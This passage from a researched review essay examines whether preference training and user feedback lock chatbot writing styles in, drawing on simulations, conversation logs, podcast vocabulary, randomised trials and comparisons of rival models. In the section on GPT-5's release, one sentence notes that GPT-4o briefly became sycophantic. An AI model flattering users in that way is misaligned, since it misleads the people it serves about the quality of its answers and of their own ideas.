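The threshold is also easy to pass only if the AI's trust in each user stays the same as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to trust each member of a large group less. If an AI gave all its users together the weight of one person, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require λ₂ to exceed 1, meaning that users would have to trust the AI more than themselves. Users could make the same mistake about the quality of writing, even though a style has no true value, by treating a chatbot's style as independent evidence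 of what good writing is.

The researchers also simulated the loop in ordinary language, with 100 copies of the small model GPT-4.1-nano playing people. The topics came from a Reddit debating forum: whether public discourse has become stupider since 2016, whether population decline is good for future generations, the *Citizens United* ruling on campaign spending, and the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. In each round, another copy of the model, playing a trusted authority, read everyone's opinions and sent back a summary, and the simulated people updated their views. On all four topics, opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. Opinions on Ginsburg began in two camps, averaging near the middle, but after 200 rounds nearly all of them were around 0.9.

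Much of the result follows from the simulation's design, because the researchers told the agents how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the topics. The drift to an extreme is more surprising, since averaging opinions should leave a group near the middle, but it may reflect GPT-4.1-nano's own leanings. Repeated runs on one topic would support history dependence if some ended near 0.1 and others near 0.9, but not if they all ended on the same side.

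### Ideas in real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real people in WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted concepts from the users' messages and arranged them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Their main measure of diversity is 1 if all the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. They focused on value-laden concepts, such as those about morality, politics or religion.

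Over time, the diversity of value-laden concepts fell in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. The diversity of all concepts fell for both.

Qiu and colleagues also checked whether diversity turned downward when a new version, trained on more recent human data, replaced an old one. On the main measure, it did at all three updates they could test, though other measures gave less consistent results. The timing suggests that the updates mattered but doesn't show why. A new version might attract different requests because it is better at different tasks, and the researchers say they are not certain what caused the drops.

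A further analysis followed the most active 1% of users to see whether the same people's messages became less varied after more updates. All six tests pointed to a decline, but only two were statistically significant, and the test using the main measure was not (p = 0.07). The tests used overlapping data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement across six separate experiments would be.

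Even a clear decline would be little evidence of a change in style preferences, because the analysis measures the ideas in users' messages, and people can write about fewer ideas without giving bulleted answers higher ratings. Qiu and colleagues suggest using a browser extension that alters a chatbot's outputs for randomly chosen people. The extension could show some people bulleted answers and others prose for a month, and then both groups could compare the two formats. This would directly test whether people come to prefer the format they see more often.

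### From chatbots into speech

The evidence that people pick up chatbots' habits is stronger. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 824,634 podcast episodes, in a corpus they have since extended to April 2026. They kept only unscripted conversation, to exclude speakers reading out chatbot-written text. They compared each word that ChatGPT favours with a combination of other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

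Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44% more science and technology episodes than this comparison predicted. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, but there was none in sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, and for 13 of those the increase was unlikely to be due to chance. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia*, found a similar increase in talks at machine-learning conferences, although speakers often prepare those in advance.

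Yakura and colleagues then tested a chatbot's influence on 496 people. Participants played a picture-guessing game with the chatbot, which used one of two synonyms for each item, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud, using the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. When they had to choose between the two words, they chose the chatbot's 63% of the time. The researchers had picked the chatbot's words at random, so without its influence participants would have chosen them about 50% of the time. Only 15 participants noticed anything odd about its vocabulary.

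If exposure moved ratings of styles this much, it would easily pass the 55% needed for a growing lead with β at 0.1. But "mug" and "cup" are almost interchangeable, so people had little reason to resist, and the researchers measured the effect within minutes. Participants were also choosing a word for an object rather than judging which of two answers was better. The experiment shows that a short conversation can change a speaker's habits, but not that the speaker would rate an answer higher for using "mug".

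### Shifting ratings and missing GPT-4o

People's ratings can change without their tastes changing. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the scoring rules of a simple delivery game and asked them to compare pairs of routes. People can judge a route by the points it earns or by how good its decisions are, and the two methods can favor different routes. For example, a route can earn many points only because it started near the goal.

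The researchers tried to move people toward one standard or the other without changing the scoring rules. Showing people the relevant numbers and training them to calculate those numbers both worked for either standard. Changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" had a small effect in the intended direction, but asking which path reflected better decision-making made no significant difference. After the training, only the simpler standard, counting points, clearly carried over to a new game.

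These experiments are small, with only nine or ten people per group except in the test that displayed the numbers, and they involve games, not text. But they show that ratings depend partly on what raters think they should look for. If raters learn what a good answer looks like from a chatbot's own answers, or from guidelines based on them, they could keep choosing its style without liking it any more than before. However, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues influenced people openly and did not test whether simply seeing a model's outputs has this effect.

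The reaction to GPT-5's release in August 2025 suggests that some users become attached to a particular model. OpenAI had released GPT-5 to replace GPT-4o, which had briefly become sycophantic that April. Users complained, and within a week OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Back its GPT-4o Model to ChatGPT Following GPT-5 Criticism* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted the company had underestimated how much people valued some of GPT-4o's qualities, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways.

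Familiarity may explain part of this, but those users might have liked GPT-4o just as much on their first day. Some of the anger was also about the system that decided which model would answer each request, according to Goldman (2025) in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*. People who complain are rarely typical of all users. A fairer test would ask both GPT-4o's regular users and people who had never used either model to compare the two without knowing which was which, and see whether the regular users preferred GPT-4o by a wider margin.

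The campaign did show that users can keep an old style available without rating a single answer.

### Tiring of a warm style

The best direct test of changing taste is a randomised trial by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They altered the internal activity of one language model to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, and assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks and rated it after each conversation.

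At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, because ratings of the warm versions had fallen and ratings of the cold ones had risen by about as much. Helpfulness ratings did not differ between warm and cold versions and stayed roughly stable.

These results count against the idea that people simply come to prefer what they get. Users of the cold versions came to like them more, as mere exposure predicts, but users of the more popular style liked it less over time, and its lead shrank. Users also found the most extreme warmth less appealing than a moderate amount, so training on ratings would not keep making a model warmer.

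People can want more of a style without enjoying it more. Those who had used the warm versions said they were about 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, and they were sadder when conversations ended. About 23% of participants came to miss the AI more while liking it less. If developers reward time spent or return visits, a warm style could therefore persist even as people enjoy it less. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the kind of AI people want in future may depend partly on the kind they use now, although their evidence for that link is only a correlation.

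### Learning to dislike AI style

People may also turn against a style because they recognise it. In the podcasts, use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell. By early 2026 it was 15% below the predicted level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in a general sample. Yakura and colleagues think speakers began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing. OpenAI's models had also largely stopped using it. Lower exposure could explain a return to the predicted level, but it doesn't easily explain a fall below it. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" stayed common, perhaps because fewer people had noticed them.

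*Writing in Symbiosis* (2025) reports a similar rise and fall in written English. By its measure, writing became more like AI text in early 2023 and started to move back later that year, especially in online discussion. The paper attributes the reversal to people avoiding a style that had become stigmatized.

A more recent case is the phrase "rather than". Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, found it about seven times as often in language-technology papers from 2026 as in papers from 2019. When OpenAI's GPT-6-sol wrote papers from the same titles and abstracts, it used the phrase even more often. Two of the researchers read 1,000 examples without knowing where each came from. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying, but one marked 11.5% of the 2026 uses as annoying and the other 8.3%. They estimated that each reader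 would find at least one annoying use in about half of the 2026 papers.

Both readers expected this result, and they rarely agreed on which uses were annoying. But in two datasets where people had compared chatbots' answers, an answer containing "rather than" had higher odds of winning, by 24% in one and 37% in the other, after the researchers adjusted for length. Four reward models also scored sentences higher with a "rather than" clause than with another clause of the same length.

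Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the phrase sounds careful in a single answer and becomes irritating only when it is repeated. A rater comparing two answers cannot report that irritation. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the preference data came from general questions and the annoyance came from scientific papers. They also tested an openly documented model, Tülu 3 8B, at three stages of training and found that preference training did not make it use the phrase more.

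Other studies find that people often complain about AI writing but still choose it. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a language model had revised, particularly for clarity and excitement, even though a group of the participants mostly expressed negative views of AI writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) finds that heavy users of AI recognise that it weakens their voice and creativity, yet are just as satisfied with the results. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) reports that readers see AI texts as kitschy, but also describes research in which people liked AI poems because they were easier to understand.

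Readers' preference for AI writing seems to depend on their expertise. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with graduate training in creative writing strongly preferred human writing to the output of ordinary prompted models, while other college-educated readers rated the AI's writing quality higher. Mainly the trained readers disliked text that was easier to detect as AI-written. When the researchers trained the models further on copyrighted books, both groups preferred the AI's version, so the trained readers were objecting to a recognisable style rather than to all AI writing.

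### How a backlash would weaken the loop

If people like a style less as they see more of it, k in the earlier formula is negative. Suppose A has 60% of the outputs, β is 0.1, and 47.5% of people would prefer A if the model produced only A. A would soon lose its early lead. Its share would drop to 45% in the next round, then rise to about 52%, and settle near an even split.

A stronger backlash would make styles go in and out of fashion. If about 43% of people would prefer A after using only A, its share would go from 60% to 35%, then to 71% and then to 23%, because training amplifies each change in taste. No style would be locked in, but most outputs in any round would still look alike. Lighter training or keeping some older data would reduce these swings.

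This happens only if the backlash reaches the ratings. If a developer asks new people to judge a warm style each time, they will keep reporting its first-day appeal, and the data will never include the boredom that Kirk and colleagues found after twenty sessions. Comparisons of single answers also miss irritation that builds up over many answers. Ratings from long-term users, or of many answers at once, would be more likely to show the backlash. The model must also keep producing the alternative often enough for people to choose it.

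A backlash against one phrase may also leave the underlying habit in place. When Zamaraeva and colleagues had GPT-6-sol revise the papers it had written from 2026 abstracts, "rather than" fell from 2.24 to 1.89 uses per thousand words, while "X, not Y" constructions, which serve a similar purpose, rose from 1.42 to 1.94.

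## Do separately trained models settle on different styles?

Rival models often give similar answers to the same request, but their wording and formatting differ enough for a classifier to tell which model wrote a text. Early luck in the ratings could have caused these differences, but so could differences in training data, methods or developers' decisions. Experiments that repeat the same training with new random choices find little variation, but they don't repeat the loop in which changes to the model affect later ratings.

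Comparing rival models follows the same logic as comparing the parallel worlds in the music experiments. If chance determined which styles became popular, separately trained models should have settled on different ones, whereas shared tastes among raters should have made the models similar.

### Similar ideas

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests based on real chatbot conversations and had each model answer every request 50 times. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Identical texts have a similarity of 1, and random pairs of answers scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

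In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models was 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". The 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average.

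*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these numbers exaggerate the similarity. It found that answers to the same request typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs score above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of the original tests, so some real similarity remains. The figure of eight models is also hard to interpret, because it would be one if the models' answers were completely separate and about 22 if they were completely mixed.

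Schaeffer and colleagues still found strong agreement on some requests. When they asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers mentioned a river. That much agreement would be unlikely if each model's favourite had been set separately by chance. But people have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, and nobody knows whether models do it more than people without human answers to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

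### Recognisable writing

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, looked for differences instead. They collected 11,000 answers from each of five chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and trained a classifier on 10,000 of each. It identified the source of 97.1% of the remaining answers, when guessing would have got 20% right. To find out which features mattered, they altered the texts and trained new classifiers:

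| What the classifier saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Letters in random order | 39.1% |
| Formatting only | 73.1% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

Word choice alone is enough to identify the chatbot behind most answers. GPT-4o often wrote "certainly" and "overall", while Claude preferred "according to" and "based on". The first word or word fragment was enough about half the time. Formatting also helped, since GPT-4o used more bold text and headers than Claude. The results for paraphrases and translations suggest that the chatbots also differ in what they include and how much detail they give, although a paraphrase can preserve an answer's length and the order of its points.

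Many small differences between two models can be enough to identify which one wrote an answer with high accuracy. Suppose the models differ on 100 independent features, each of which appears in 60% of one model's answers and 40% of the other's. Guessing from any one feature would be right 60% of the time, but guessing from all 100 would be right about 98% of the time.

### Same meaning, different form

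Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, measured both kinds of resemblance in the same answers. They compared 18 models on 279 requests using 25 measures, including meaning, length, headers and stock openings. For each measure, they calculated

similarity between models = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

where D is the average difference between two answers. D_within compares answers to the same request from one model, D_between compares answers to the same request from different models, and D_random compares answers picked at random from all models and requests. A score of 1 means that two models' answers differ no more than one model's own answers do. A score of 0 means that they differ as much as random pairs.

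The score was 0.91 for overall meaning, 0.70 for whether an answer used lists, 0.43 for length, 0.24 for whether it used headers, and about 0.1 for stock openings and closings. The models' answers were therefore similar in content, but each model tended to present that content differently.

The study also shows why embeddings and classifiers gave such different impressions. When people rated 90 pairs of answers, embedding similarity correlated moderately with their ratings of similarity in meaning (0.42) but almost not at all with their ratings of similarity in form (0.14, which could be chance). *Artificial Hivemind* is therefore mainly evidence about ideas. The work of Sun and colleagues is more relevant to style in the sense of length, formatting and stock words, and it suggests that models diverge.

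Some of these stylistic differences have grown. Qiu, Hu and colleagues compared models from five families released in 2024 and 2026. The average difference between families rose by 169% for closings, 85% for openings and 32% for length, but fell by 40% for the use of lists. Each model's own answers also became more alike on most measures. Chance differences that compounded from one release to the next could produce this pattern, but so could companies trying to give their products a distinct voice. The models' sizes and designs also changed between releases.

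### Why rivals are not parallel worlds

The music worlds had the same starting point, randomly assigned listeners and no contact with one another. Rival models meet none of these conditions.

Separately trained models share much of their pretraining text, which can make them alike before anyone rates an answer. The text isn't identical, though, and the models already differ at this stage. Sun and colleagues' classifier identified which of four base models wrote a text 87.3% of the time, compared with 96.3% for the versions tuned to follow instructions. The base models were given different prompts from the tuned ones, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of tuning. From formatting alone, the classifier was right 38.5% of the time for base models and 77.7% for tuned ones, which suggests that distinctive formatting mostly develops after pretraining.

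Different starting points could also make models learn different things from the same ratings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models built on Llama lean toward words about agency, while those built on Gemma lean toward words about communion. Models also differ in how much variety survives training. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports much less variety in the tuned Qwen3-14B than in two smaller tuned models, and suggests that size and training methods explain the gap.

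Developers may hire raters through the same companies and compete on the same public leaderboards, such as Arena. Both would push models toward similar styles. But if two groups of raters work from similar guidelines, their ratings are not independent evidence of what people in general like.

Models also learn from one another's outputs. When Sun and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When they instead trained one copy of a Qwen model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's, a classifier could tell the copies apart 98.9% of the time. A classifier trained without any Grok-2 answers attributed 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. That could be a sign of copying, although the classifier had to choose one of the five models in its training data.

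Copying between models makes their styles less independent, just as letting listeners in one music world see another world's chart would make the charts less independent. A style that one early chatbot acquired by accident could spread to its rivals, so similarity between models doesn't rule out luck.

Developers choose some styles deliberately. OpenAI designed a "Nerdy" personality, and Meta removed phrases that its characters overused. Such choices probably explain some of the differences between rival models, but not all of the differences disappear when users ask for a particular format. When Sun and colleagues told four tuned models to write in plain text, the classifier still identified the right model 91.4% of the time.

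### Before and after preference training

Following a model through its training avoids some of these problems. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) does this for two openly documented model families, Tülu 3 and OLMo 3, using the same 100 requests as *Artificial Hivemind*. The answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, and later stages made them only slightly more similar. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) likewise finds that a version of OLMo 3 already concentrated its answers to a set of puzzles after supervised fine-tuning.

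Fortier and colleagues asked three base models for metaphors, using a prompt that imitated a helpful assistant. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. But Llama compared time to a river in 87% of its answers, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85% and 76% of theirs. Separately trained models can therefore strongly favour different metaphors before anyone rates their answers.

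Favourites were also easier to strengthen than rare options. The researchers fine-tuned Llama on about 1,000 examples, adding one new metaphor for each of five topics. When the new metaphor used the model's favourite comparison, that comparison's share rose to between 48% and 92%, depending on the topic. When it used the sixth most common comparison, the share reached only 1% to 12%. Adding a metaphor that compared time to a sandwich had no effect, but the model did learn it when the researchers repeated it five to seven times. Fortier and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify a favourite but not introduce one is therefore too strong.

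These experiments concern ideas, and styles may behave differently. When Qiu, Hu and colleagues compared OLMo 3 with Tülu 3, the average difference in meaning fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after preference training. But by the end of training, the models differed more in their headers, openings and closings than they had after supervised fine-tuning. Each model had already picked up its own conventions from the example answers it was trained on, so later training may have enlarged existing differences even if luck played no part in the ratings.

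Models trained on the same data can settle on different styles for a systematic reason, such as their size. *Echo Chamber* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made small models settle on one format for mathematical answers. Models with 150 million parameters mostly ended up using computer code, while those with a billion tended to use ordinary language. In one case, ordinary language became dominant although it had been the rarest format at first and code had been more accurate. Someone comparing only the finished models could easily have mistaken these results for luck.

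### Repeating the training

The experiments closest to rerunning history repeat training with a new random seed, the number that determines a computer's random choices. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this with political opinions in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*. They chose survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans gave different answers, then trained three base models on mixtures of the two parties' answers. As the theory of one-round training predicts, the models exaggerated the majority in their training examples. After supervised fine-tuning on examples that were 60% Democratic, 72% of Llama's answers matched the Democrats', not counting answers that matched neither party.

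The experiments used five sequences of training methods, with three seeds each. The amplification appeared every time, and the standard deviation between seeds was typically 1 to 8 percentage points. For supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO, it was only 1 to 2 points.

Luck should matter most when the data are evenly split. The DPO results imply a standard deviation of at most about 8 points in that case, which is far too small for some runs to have become overwhelmingly Democratic and others overwhelmingly Republican. But the score averages about 100 questions, so chance could have picked different winners on individual questions in each run and still left the average near 50%.

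The seeds changed the order of the examples and other random choices, but not the examples themselves. The experiment therefore didn't test the effect of chance in who rates the answers, and the models' answers had no effect on which opinions they learned from. Seed tests can also fail unnoticed. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) describes a bug that made runs with supposedly different seeds identical. After the bug was fixed, the accuracy of a small model trained with DPO had a standard deviation of about 2 points across seeds, but that comparison used only two seeds.

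Liu and colleagues found more evidence that an existing lead can last. They gave copies of Llama different political leanings, then trained them further on new mixtures of data. Supervised fine-tuning on balanced data removed the leanings, but DPO on balanced data left most of them in place. DPO removed a strong leaning only when a clear majority of the examples came from the other party. This fits the theory, since balanced comparisons reward both sides equally and so don't push the model away from the reference model.

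Training that included another method, GRPO, could not restore balance in some copies, whatever the mixture. GRPO rewards each of a model's answers relative to its other answers to the same question. If the model always gives the same answer, there is nothing to compare, just as comparing two bulleted answers provides no information about prose. A lead that arose by luck could become locked in this way, but the researchers created these leads deliberately.

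Training copies of a model on ratings from different groups could show whether luck creates such leads, provided the groups have the same tastes on average. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes training separate models on ratings from different demographic groups, but differences between those models could reflect what each group likes. A better test would randomly divide one population of raters among several copies of the same model and train each copy for many rounds on its own group's ratings. For a second set of copies, the raters would keep judging the original model's answers. If copies in the first set drifted further apart from each other than copies in the second, feedback between rounds would be the likely cause.
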